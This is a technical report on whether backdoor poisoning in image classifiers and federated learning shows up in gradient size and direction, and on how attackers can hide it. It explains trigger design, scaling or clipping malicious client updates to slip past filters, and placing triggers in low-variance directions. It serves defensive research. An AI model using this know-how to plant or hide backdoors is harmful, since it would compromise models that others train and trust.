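# How backdoor training shows in gradients, and how far an attacker can hide it

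## Backdoors, gradients and what is being compared

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so tests on ordinary data don't reveal the backdoor. Some researchers look for backdoors during training by examining the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to calculate how to change the model at each step. The idea is that learning a hidden rule requires different changes than learning the ordinary task, and that someone monitoring the gradients could notice the difference.

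Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, built a simple backdoor using FashionMNIST, a public collection of greyscale clothing pictures, 28 pixels by 28, in ten categories, with 60,000 pictures for training. They picked 600 of the training pictures (1%) at random from any category, put a white square in the top-left corner of each, labelled them all "coat" and added them to the clean set. The square ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14, which is a quarter of the picture. The altered pictures all fit the rule that a white square in the corner means "coat". A model that has learned this rule still labels a normal picture of a sandal correctly, but labels the same picture "coat" when the square is added.

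The white square is the trigger and "coat" is the target label. The 600 altered pictures are poisoned examples, and the rest are clean examples. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, measures the result with two numbers that most of the field uses. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target label. FashionMNIST has 1,000 test pictures per category, so a tester could put the square on the 9,000 that are not coats. If the model calls 8,550 of them coats, the attack success rate is 95%. The attacker wants both numbers high, because a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack.

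NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first attack of this kind to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which made a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, distinguish artificial triggers, such as squares and notes, from semantic triggers, which are natural features of the input. If the trigger is "a green car", the attacker does not need to alter the image.

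### Loss, gradient and one step of training

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. Suppose a model that has seen only clean clothing gives the sandal with the white square a 2% chance of being a coat. The label is "coat", so the loss is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. A real coat that the model recognises with 90% confidence has a loss of about 0.1.

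The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter of the model, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. Computed on a single example, it is a per-example gradient. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small batch of $m$ examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

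$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Hong and colleagues used batches of 100 in the white-square experiment. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the average batch held one poisoned example, so only one of the 100 terms in the sum trained the model on the backdoor.

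How much one term matters depends on its size and direction. Its size is its norm, or Euclidean length, $\|g\| = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots}$. The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = (a \cdot b)/(\|a\|\|b\|)$, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

A model with only two parameters can show how a poisoned gradient differs from clean ones in both length and direction. Suppose a batch of 100 contains 99 clean examples, each with gradient (0.3, 0.4) and norm 0.5, and one poisoned example with gradient (4, −3) and norm 5. The poisoned gradient is ten times as long as each clean one. It is also perpendicular to them, since the dot product is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The batch average is (0.337, 0.366), so the poisoned example turns the step by nearly six degrees.

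Shortening the poisoned gradient to norm 0.5, the length of the clean ones, makes it (0.4, −0.3). The cosine is still 0, but the average is now (0.301, 0.393) and the step turns by little more than half a degree. Limiting a gradient's size therefore reduces its influence without changing its direction. A detector that measures only direction will miss a difference in size.

Gradients in real models have many dimensions, and in a space with a million dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within a few thousandths of 0. A poisoned gradient perpendicular to the clean average is therefore not suspicious in itself. The useful comparison is with the cosines between clean gradients.

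### Two things called a malicious gradient

The literature uses "malicious gradient" for two objects, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other.

The first is the gradient of a single poisoned example. The trainer collects data, some of it from untrusted sources, and computes every gradient itself. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a detector for this setting. It computes a gradient at one fixed layer for each example in an untrusted dataset meant for fine-tuning a language model, and tries to pick out the poisoned examples before training begins. The attacker only supplies some of the data. In the words of Hong and colleagues, such an attacker "cannot directly manipulate the gradients" but can influence them, sometimes considerably, through the poison. For example, Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack listed by NIST, uses gradient alignment to choose changes to the data based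 on the gradients they produce. Still, the attacker does not choose the batches or set the parameters at which the trainer computes the gradients, and those parameters change after every step.

The second object is the client update in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed this way of training for data that people would rather keep on their own devices, such as what they type on a phone. A central server holds the model. In each round it picks a random fraction of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The client update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion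 to its data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round. This rule is federated averaging. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps before it sends anything, so its update adds up 300 gradients, each computed at slightly different parameters.

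Calling a client's update a gradient is exact in the simplest variant that McMahan and colleagues describe, where each client sends a single gradient. For the general case, Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, pointed out that federated averaging equals one step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 if the average update, with its sign reversed, is treated as the gradient. They called this a "pseudo-gradient", and *FDA-Opt* (2025) keeps the term for federated fine-tuning. Others drop the prefix. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, write of clients uploading "gradients", including "malicious gradients", when referring to the results of local training. The reversed sign can mislead anyone comparing figures across papers, because an update points downhill and a gradient points uphill.

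Honest client updates also differ from one another far more than someone used to training on centralized data might expect. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's examples look like a random draw from the whole. Data on phones are not IID, because one owner photographs shoes and another photographs children. McMahan and colleagues call this the non-IID setting, and note that the loss on one client's data may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. The server therefore receives widely scattered updates and, because the data stay on the devices, it cannot inspect a client's dataset to find out why one update lies far from the rest.

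A malicious client computes its update on a machine it controls, so it can shape the update before the server receives it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that such an attacker can ignore "the prescribed client loss function or training scheme" and, if it can see the model or the honest updates, may be able to match the honest updates' magnitude and variance. The client can shorten an update that is too long. It can also train from the start with a penalty for straying from the current shared model, as in one of the attacks that Hu and colleagues review. A supplier of poisoned data never holds the gradient and can influence it only by choosing different examples, with no control over the trainer's computation.

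Attackers can also make their updates larger. Among ten clients with equal amounts of data, each update counts for a tenth, so some attackers multiply theirs to make up for the dilution. A very large malicious update may come from that multiplication, so it is poor evidence that learning a backdoor makes gradients large.

Hu and colleagues distinguish malicious clients who only alter their local data from those who also change the parameters after training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats the first kind as a special case of the second, since a client could directly send any update that altered data would produce. Nobody had shown that altered data can reproduce every update an attacker could write by hand, and the survey conjectures that it cannot. Gradients don't help the defender in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, where a customer hands all of the training to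 a malicious company and receives only the finished parameters, so only the attacker sees the gradients.

### The claim in three parts

This report examines the claim that backdoor gradients are larger than ordinary ones, that they point in a different direction, and that an attacker cannot remove both differences without losing the backdoor. Hong and colleagues proposed the first two parts in 2020, for poisoning in general. A defender needs the third part to hold against an attacker who knows about the first two.

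A backdoor that works even though its poisoned examples have gradient norms no larger than those of clean examples would count against the first part. So would a difference that exists only on average. Clean data contain mislabeled and unusual images, and if these have gradients as large as those of the poisoned examples, a threshold on the norm will also catch many clean examples. A difference that vanishes once the model has learned the trigger helps only someone who measures early. For client updates, the fair comparison is with honest clients who trained for the same number of steps on equally unusual data, after removing the attacker's deliberate scaling.

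An attacker has hidden the direction of the poisoned gradients if they agree with the clean ones as well as the clean ones agree with each other. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Suppose one brand sews a white tag on every coat, and the tag always shows in the top-left corner of the picture. The model would learn from clean pictures that a white square means "coat", and the gradients from those pictures could look much like the attacker's. An unusual direction is therefore a sign that the model is learning something unusual, but the defender still has to find out whether it is a backdoor.

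The third part is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to test. Fenaux and colleagues describe an attack by a single number, the distance $\delta$ between the average honest update $a$ and the average malicious update $b$. Size and direction both enter into it:

$$\delta^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\|a\|\|b\|\cos(a,b)$$

They argue that any filter that lets the model learn must accept updates within some distance of the honest ones, so a backdoored update within that distance will pass. If they are right, an attacker can always hide a backdoor, and the open question is how much of one fits within that distance. NIST writes that motivated adversaries can bypass the filters now in use by adding constraints to the attack.

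The third part would fail if an attack stayed within the honest range on both measures, kept clean accuracy intact and still reached a high success rate. If the success rate were no higher than a clean model's on the same triggered inputs, the backdoor would be gone. Some attacks fall between these outcomes because the backdoor survives but needs more malicious clients or more rounds, or fades once the attacker stops taking part. What a result shows also depends on what the attacker controls. If poisoned data alone can produce a client update that passes, a client with full control could have sent the same update. An update that was crafted directly and passes is much weaker evidence about poisoned data, because someone who only supplies data may be unable to produce it.

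## Theory: why a backdoor example should produce a different gradient

A simple formula gives the gradient of a single example in a classifier's last layer. It explains most of the differences in size and direction that Hong and colleagues reported. It also implies that both differences depend on how much the model has already learned, and that the difference in size can reverse.

### The formula for the last layer

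All the layers of a neural-network classifier except the last turn the picture into a list of numbers $h$, the feature vector. The last layer turns $h$ into one score per class, $z = Wh + b$. The matrix $W$ has a row of weights for each class, and $b$ holds one constant for each class, called a bias. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

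Let $y$ be the label written as a list, with a 1 for the labelled class $c$ and a 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is then $-\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. When the score $z_k$ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate $p_k$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if $k$ is the labelled class, and otherwise stays put. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores therefore form the error vector

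$$e = p - y$$

The weight $W_{kj}$ affects the loss only through $z_k$, where it multiplies $h_j$. Its entry in the gradient is therefore $e_k h_j$, and the whole gradient for $W$ is a grid of such products:

$$\nabla_W L = e\,h^\top, \qquad \|\nabla_W L\| = \|e\|\,\|h\|$$

The norm splits into two factors because adding up all the squares $(e_k h_j)^2$ gives the sum of the $e_k^2$ times the sum of the $h_j^2$. The dot product of two gradients splits in the same way, into $(e_1 \cdot e_2)(h_1 \cdot h_2)$, and dividing by the norms gives the cosine similarity:

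$$\cos(\nabla_1, \nabla_2) = \cos(e_1, e_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2)$$

A poisoned example can differ from clean ones in both factors, since the false label changes $e$ and the trigger changes $h$. The bias gradient is $e$ alone, so an excess of examples with one label can show up there regardless of what the pictures contain.

### Size before and after learning

Take the sandal with the white square again. Suppose the model already fits the clean data and gives an ordinary sandal a 99% chance of being a sandal, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other nine classes. The error vector has the entry −0.01 for "sandal" and about 0.0011 for every other class, so its norm is

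$$\|e\| = 0.01\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 0.0105$$

The attacker now adds the square and changes the label to "coat". A model that has not learned the trigger gives the same probabilities as before. The entry for "sandal" becomes 0.99, the entry for "coat" becomes 0.0011 − 1 = −0.9989, and the norm is 1.41, about 130 times the clean value. If the two feature vectors are equally long, the poisoned gradient is longer than the clean one by the same factor. In a batch with 99 clean examples and one poisoned example, the clean error norms add up to 1.04, so the poisoned gradient would be longer than the sum of the clean gradients even if those all pointed the same way.

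As the model learns the trigger, the probability of "coat" rises and the error shrinks. When the probability reaches 99.9%, the error is about 0.001, a tenth of the clean value.

| State of the model | Error norm, clean sandal | Error norm, triggered sandal labelled "coat" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 10% for every class | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clean task fitted, trigger not learned | 0.0105 | 1.41 | 133 |
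| Trigger half learned: 50% coat, 50% sandal | 0.0105 | 0.71 | 67 |
| Trigger learned to 99% | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 1 |
| Trigger learned to 99.9% | 0.0105 | 0.00105 | 0.1 |

Whether the gradient norm can reveal poisoned examples therefore depends on when it is measured. A detector that flags the longest gradients would work in the second and third rows of the table. In the last row it would flag clean examples, because the poisoned ones would be among the shortest. Flagging very short gradients would not help much either, because a typical coat that the model recognises easily also has a short gradient.

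A mislabelled clean example can have as large an error as a backdoor example, even when the backdoor error is at its peak. If someone labels an ordinary sandal "coat" by mistake, the error norm is also 1.41. The norm can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, which is its value when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class. If a last-layer gradient is much longer than those of mislabelled clean examples, its feature vector must therefore be longer too.

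The last row occurs only if the model fits triggered examples better than clean ones. There is good reason to expect this, because all the poisoned examples share one pattern that predicts the label perfectly, while real coats vary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They gave a network an extra branch of only two layers that ran from the input straight to the classifier, and averaged the outputs of the two branches. Under five different attacks, this short branch was enough to learn the trigger early in training. In the early epochs (passes through the data), it had a higher attack success rate than the main branch but lower clean accuracy.

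Zhu and colleagues also compared the gradients that the two branches received at their outputs, under eight attacks. The norms were about equal at the start. Within six epochs, the short branch's gradient on poisoned examples was more than 20 times as long as the main branch's for the BadNets attack, and more than 1,000 times as long for two others. On clean examples the ratio stayed near 1. These ratios compare two branches on the same examples, so they are not evidence that poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones. Their explanation is that once the short branch fits the trigger, the loss on poisoned examples falls and so does the gradient, which leaves the main branch little to learn the backdoor from. They add that this is temporary and that without intervention the main branch eventually memorises the trigger too.

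Early learning of the trigger also makes the factor of 130 unlikely when a model trains from scratch. Suppose the model learns the trigger while it still gives clean sandals only a 60% chance of being sandals. A clean sandal then has an error norm of 0.42, and a triggered sandal that the model has not yet learned has an error norm of 1.14, only 2.7 times as large. Many mislabelled or difficult clean pictures would have larger error norms than that. The large gap is more likely in fine-tuning, where the model has often mastered the clean task before it sees the first poisoned example.

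### Direction: collision and insertion

Judging whether a poisoned gradient points in an unusual direction requires knowing the usual range of cosines between clean gradients. Under the even-spread assumption, the error vectors of two well-fitted clean examples have cosine 1 if the examples share a class and −1/9 (about −0.11) if they don't. In many networks the features are never negative, so the cosine of two feature vectors lies between 0 and 1. Clean gradients in those networks then have cosines between 0 and 1 within a class and between −0.11 and 0 across classes. Real models spread their error less evenly, since a model may give a boot a higher probability of being a sandal than a bag, but these ranges are a reasonable baseline.

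Poisoning can attach a conflicting label to features the model already uses, which is called feature collision. In the simplest case, the attacker labels ordinary sandals "coat". A semantic trigger such as a green car would do the same if the model already has features for green things and for cars. The poisoned sandal has nearly the same feature vector as clean sandals, so $\cos(h_1,h_2)$ is close to 1 and the cosine between the gradients depends mainly on the error vectors. The error vector's entry for "sandal" is negative for a clean sandal, so a training step raises that score, but positive for the poisoned one, so a step lowers it. With only two classes, the error vectors are exactly opposite and the cosine is −1. With ten classes, the cosine is close to −1 if the model assigns nearly all of the clean sandal's remaining probability to "coat", and −0.74 if that probability is spread evenly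 over the other classes. Both values are far outside the clean range, but a sandal labelled "coat" by mistake would produce them too.

Feature insertion teaches the model something new, such as the white square. Write the feature vector of the triggered sandal as $h + t$, where $h$ is the ordinary sandal and $t$ is what the square adds, and suppose that $t$ is perpendicular to $h$. Then

$$\cos(h,\, h+t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \|t\|^2/\|h\|^2}}$$

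If $t$ is ten times as long as $h$, the feature cosine is about 0.1, and the cosine with a clean sandal's gradient is −0.74 × 0.1, or about −0.07. This is the near-zero cosine that is the textbook result for insertion. If $t$ is a fifth as long as $h$, the feature cosine is 0.98 and the gradient cosine is −0.73, almost the same as for a collision. A trigger that barely changes the network's features therefore starts out as a labelling conflict, and its gradient turns towards perpendicular to the clean gradient only as the network builds a strong feature for the trigger.

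A cosine of −0.07 is ordinary between clean gradients of different classes. The poisoned example looks anomalous only when compared with others that have the same label. Clean coats should have similar gradients. The triggered sandal's error vector has a cosine of 0.75 with a clean coat's, but its feature vector may have little in common with the coat's, in which case the product of the two cosines will be small. A detector therefore has a better chance if it groups examples by label before comparing gradient directions than if it compares every example with the overall average.

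The gradient's direction also changes with training. Once the model gives the triggered sandal a 99.9% chance of being a coat, its error vector points the same way as a clean coat's, so the two gradients can differ in direction only through their feature vectors. If the network has learned to map triggered pictures to the same region as coats, the cosine approaches 1 and this difference disappears too.

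The separation between poisoned and clean features may depend on the model's starting weights. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 pictures in two dimensions. The poisoned pictures formed a fairly isolated cluster in a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but were mixed with the clean ones in a model trained from random weights. Such plots distort angles, so they can only suggest that $\cos(h_1,h_2)$ differs between the two cases.

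### Deeper layers and changing features

The last layer often holds only a small share of a model's parameters. In a fully connected layer further down, the gradient is still a product, $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the backpropagated error vector. Backpropagation multiplies $e$ by the weights of every layer above and sets the entries of units that were inactive for this example to zero. If $e$ shrinks towards zero, the gradient therefore shrinks in every layer. The factor of 130 is specific to the last layer, because the weights can enlarge one example's error vector more than another's.

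Gradient directions transfer less well to earlier layers. When two examples activate different units, their errors propagate back along different paths, so gradients that are opposite in the last layer can be close to perpendicular in an earlier one. Convolutional layers and transformers also apply the same weights at many positions in an image or text, so their gradient is a sum of products, one for each position, and its cosine no longer splits neatly into an error part and a feature part.

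Angles between inputs also shrink on the way up. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, bound how the angle between two inputs changes in a wide layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. For weights that are still close to their random starting values, an angle $\theta$ at the input gives approximately this cosine at the output:

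$$\cos\theta_{\text{out}} \approx \cos\theta + \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta\right)$$

For perpendicular inputs, the cosine is $1/\pi$, or 0.32, after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. An input perpendicular to the clean data can therefore produce a perpendicular gradient in the first layer and a much less distinctive one in the last. Training may later make the features less similar, but measurements taken early in training could miss a difference in the last layer that is clear in the first.

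The last-layer formula also takes $h$ as given at a single moment, but over many steps the earlier layers change $h$ in response to the poison. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much this matters in a very small model, a linear classifier plus one unit that squares its input. The squaring unit stays unused when the training data are clean, but poisoned examples turn it into a detector for the trigger.

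Let $\pi$ now stand for the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the trigger. The strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the features are fixed, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if they are learned. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong with fixed features and about three times as strong with learned ones. On a task based on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack success rate was 15% with fixed features and 97% with learned ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case.

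The result is idealised because Seddik and Seddik align the squaring unit with the trigger in advance, although they report that a unit trained by gradient descent reaches 60% to 95% of the best possible overlap. If the result holds more widely, anyone who reasons from fixed features will overestimate how conspicuous a trigger has to be.

### Why a very strong trigger leaves little behind

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear models, a stronger trigger in the training data makes a stronger backdoor only up to a point. The clean data form two classes, scattered around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share $\phi$ of the training set from the negative class, adds $\alpha v$ to each point, where $v$ is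 a direction of length 1, and changes the labels to positive. The trainer then fits a weight vector $\theta$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and classifies a new point $x$ by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$.

The quantity that decides the attack's success is the trigger alignment $T = v \cdot \theta$, the weight that the trained model places on the trigger direction. Flynn and colleagues study large datasets in which the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction or multiple of the number of examples, and they assume that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$. For the squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between a score and its target of 1 or −1, they obtain

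$$T(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

with the constants

$$A = \tau\phi g_v\left(1 + 2\tau(1-\phi)g_\mu\right), \quad B = 1 + \tau g_\mu, \quad C = \tau\phi g_v\left(1 + \tau(1-\phi)g_\mu\right)$$

Here $g_\mu = \mu^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu$ and $g_v = v^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, corrects for the limited amount of data and does not depend on the trigger's strength. For a weak trigger, $T$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For a very strong one, the squared term in the denominator dominates and $T$ falls roughly as $1/\alpha$. $T$ is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$.

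For example, suppose the data vary equally in all directions ($\Sigma = I$), there are nine training examples per dimension, and $\lambda = 0.1$. These values give $\tau = 0.9$. With $\|\mu\|^2 = 4$ and 5% of the data poisoned, $g_\mu = 4$ and $g_v = 1$, so $A = 0.353$, $B = 4.6$ and $C = 0.199$. The peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{4.6/0.199}$, or about 4.8.

| Trigger strength in training, $\alpha$ | Trigger alignment, $T$ | Score added by a test trigger of the same strength, $\alpha T$ |
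|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.26 |
| 4.8 | 0.184 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 0.084 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 1.76 |

The alignment peaks at a trigger strength of 4.8, and at a strength of 50 it is less than a fifth as large. Poisoning twice as many examples moves the peak to a strength of about 3.5.

In a linear model, the gradient of one example is its error times its input. If a poisoned example has a huge trigger, a tiny weight in the trigger direction is enough to bring its score to the target, at which point the error is zero and so is the gradient. In the example above, the average score of a poisoned training point is $\alpha T$ minus $\mu\cdot\theta$. As $\alpha$ grows, these two terms approach 1.77 and 0.77, so the average score approaches exactly 1, the target value.

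Logistic regression, which uses the cross-entropy loss for two classes, behaves similarly. The gradient in the trigger's direction is the error times the trigger's strength. When the weights are zero, the error is 0.5, so a trigger of strength 5 produces a gradient of 2.5 and one of strength 50 produces 25. If training then raises the weight in that direction to 0.2, and we count only the trigger's contribution to the score, the weaker trigger has a score of 1, an error of 0.27 and a gradient of 1.3. The stronger one has a score of 10, an error of 0.00005 and a gradient of 0.002. Flynn and colleagues analyse the finished model rather than the training steps, but the same calculation implies that a stronger trigger produces a larger gradient for a shorter time, which a defender who samples gradients only occasionally could miss.

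Their theory also predicts that clean accuracy rises with $\alpha$, because strongly triggered examples are easy to fit and then interfere less with the ordinary task. They tested the predictions by training logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoned data and a test trigger of fixed strength. As $\alpha$ increased, clean accuracy rose and attack success peaked, close to the theoretical curves. ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, showed the same rise and peak with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in the corner, averaged over 25 runs. The proofs cover only two classes and linear models, so the peak in deep networks is observed but not proved.

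### Directions in which clean data barely vary

The trigger's direction affects $T$ only through $g_v$, and $T$ rises with $g_v$ at every trigger strength. If the clean data have variance $s^2$ along $v$, and $v$ is a principal axis of the data, then $g_v = 1/(\lambda + \tau s^2)$. A trigger is therefore most exposed in the direction where clean data vary least. In the worked example, lowering the variance along $v$ from 1 to 0.1, with all else unchanged, raises $g_v$ from 1 to 5.3. A trigger of strength 1 then leaves an alignment of 0.33 instead of 0.074, and the peak moves from a strength of 4.8 to 2.1.

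The gradient of a clean example has a component along $v$ equal to its error times $x \cdot v$. If the corner pixel is black in almost every clean picture, that component is almost always zero, so clean examples do almost nothing to reduce the weight that poisoned examples have put on the corner pixel.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had reached the same conclusion about direction by a different method, bounding the prediction error on clean and triggered inputs for a general class of learning methods and a fixed share of poisoned data. For Gaussian data, the most effective trigger lies along the direction of smallest variance, and its length has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the required length by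 only 1.4. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger along that direction is enough.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that a larger trigger always makes a better attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with a three-by-three-pixel patch, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 51% to 99% as the pixel value went from 1 to 30. This is compatible with the peak because they use the same trigger in training and at test time, while Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed, as when an attacker can put only a small sticker on a real stop sign. When both triggers grow together, the added score $\alpha T$ keeps rising and levels off, with no peak (last column of the table above).

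In Seddik and Seddik's equations, a weaker trigger is also enough along low-variance directions, because the required trigger strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger. They write the opposite in their text, that a weaker trigger is enough along high-variance directions, but this does not follow from their formula.

Clean gradients have almost no component in low-variance directions, so even a small component there makes a poisoned gradient unusual. That component would barely affect an ordinary cosine similarity, because the rest of the triggered picture is still a sandal and dominates the gradient. Dividing each coordinate by its usual spread among clean examples would make the component far easier to see. An attacker can therefore keep a trigger small by choosing a direction in which clean data barely vary, but that choice makes the poisoned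 gradient easier to detect for a defender who rescales the coordinates this way.

### One example against the whole dataset

Peinemann and colleagues ask when a single poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor. They first consider a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss, which is zero for any example the model classifies correctly with a sufficient margin and grows linearly otherwise. The loss has a kink at the margin, where its slope is not unique, so training uses a subgradient there in place of the gradient. Each example inside the margin contributes its input vector to the subgradient, with a sign that depends on the label, and examples beyond the margin contribute nothing.

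An example that the model has not yet learned therefore affects the subgradient in proportion to its length. If it is long enough, it determines the subgradient's component in its own direction, whatever the clean examples contribute. They prove that it keeps doing so until the model has learned it, and that a large enough patch in the same direction at test time then produces the attacker's label. The attacker needs only general facts, such as the number of training examples, their maximum length and the training method, and not the examples themselves.

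The sufficient length grows with the size of the dataset, because in the worst case every clean example opposes the poisoned one. For $n$ clean examples of length at most $R$, it grows roughly as $n$ times $R$ times the largest cosine between the poisoned example and any clean one. If that cosine is 0.1, the guarantee requires a poisoned example about 100 times as long as the longest clean one for 1,000 clean examples, and about 1,000 times as long for 10,000. An input that large would be easy to spot without computing any gradients.

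If clean data do not use a direction at all, clean examples contribute nothing to the component in that direction. The required length then depends only on the strength of the regularisation (the penalty on large weights), not on $n$. The poisoned linear model also gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as one trained without the poison. Feature insertion is complete in this case because the poisoned example's contribution to the subgradient is perpendicular to that of every clean example.

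With the squared loss, the contribution also shrinks as the prediction approaches the label, and the sufficient length is somewhat greater. The proof for deep ReLU networks tracks lengths and angles from layer to layer, and assumes very wide layers whose weights stay near their starting values.

In experiments on seven datasets, the attack worked with much shorter examples than the proofs require. On three of them (spam detection, CIFAR-10 and voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease), the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one, though for CIFAR-10 the patch at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean picture. Peinemann and colleagues state that they did not study detection. An input of ordinary length can still have an unusual gradient, because the model's error on it may be large and its direction may be rare in clean data.

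## Gradients measured during the training of image classifiers

Hong and colleagues based their claim about size and direction on gradients they tracked from epoch to epoch while training on FashionMNIST. To produce feature collisions, they overlaid a picture of a coat on a picture of a dress, kept the label "dress" and added 100 such blends to the training set. A higher blending ratio made the coat show more strongly, so the label fitted less well.

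They ran this test on two models. One was a linear classifier trained from scratch to separate 10,800 dresses and coats. The other was a small fully connected network that had already learned all ten clothing categories and was re-trained for 20 epochs with the blends added. In each epoch they averaged the gradients of the poisoned pictures and those of the clean pictures separately. They then divided the norm of the poisoned average by that of the clean average and computed the cosine between the two averages. In both models the poisoned average had the larger norm and the cosine was negative. The norm ratio was higher in the re-trained network, as the last-layer formula predicts, because this network already fitted the clean pictures and so had small clean gradients. Stronger blending raised the ratio further and pushed the cosine towards −1.

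For feature insertion, Hong and colleagues re-trained the same network for 20 epochs with the white-square pictures added, using five sizes of square. The early epochs resembled the collision runs, with a large gap in magnitude between poisoned and clean gradients. The gap then shrank, and by the end both the norm ratio and the cosine had moved closer to zero. A cosine near zero suggests that the network had learned a separate feature for the square. They plot the ratio without giving its values, but a ratio below 1 would mean that the poisoned gradients had become shorter than the clean ones, as the formula predicts for a trigger the model has learned well. Their summary that poisoned gradients have "significantly higher magnitudes" therefore applies to this backdoor only in the early epochs.

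They also extended the claim to nine published poisoning attacks, mostly by reasoning from how each attack works. They measured gradients for two of the nine, neither of which is a backdoor attack. The average norm ratio was about 2.5 for an attack that lowers a linear classifier's overall accuracy, and about 7.5 for one that uses a single poisoned example to change the prediction for one target.

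### Averages can exaggerate the difference in size

A ratio of averages can be large even when individual poisoned gradients are no longer than clean ones. If $N$ gradients all have length $\ell$ and an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their average has the norm

$$\|\bar g\| = \ell\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}}$$

which is close to $\ell\sqrt{c}$ for large $N$. Clean gradients come from ten classes and largely cancel. Poisoned gradients all push towards one label, so they cancel much less. Suppose clean gradients have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.01, while poisoned ones have length 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.64. The clean average then has norm 0.1 and the poisoned average 0.4. The ratio is 4, although each poisoned gradient is only half as long as a clean one.

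Re-training makes this worse. Training pushes the average clean gradient towards zero, so if the network has already learned the clean task when re-training begins, the ratio's denominator is very small, even if many individual clean pictures still have sizeable gradients. A defender who has to judge examples one at a time therefore can't rely on a gap between averages.

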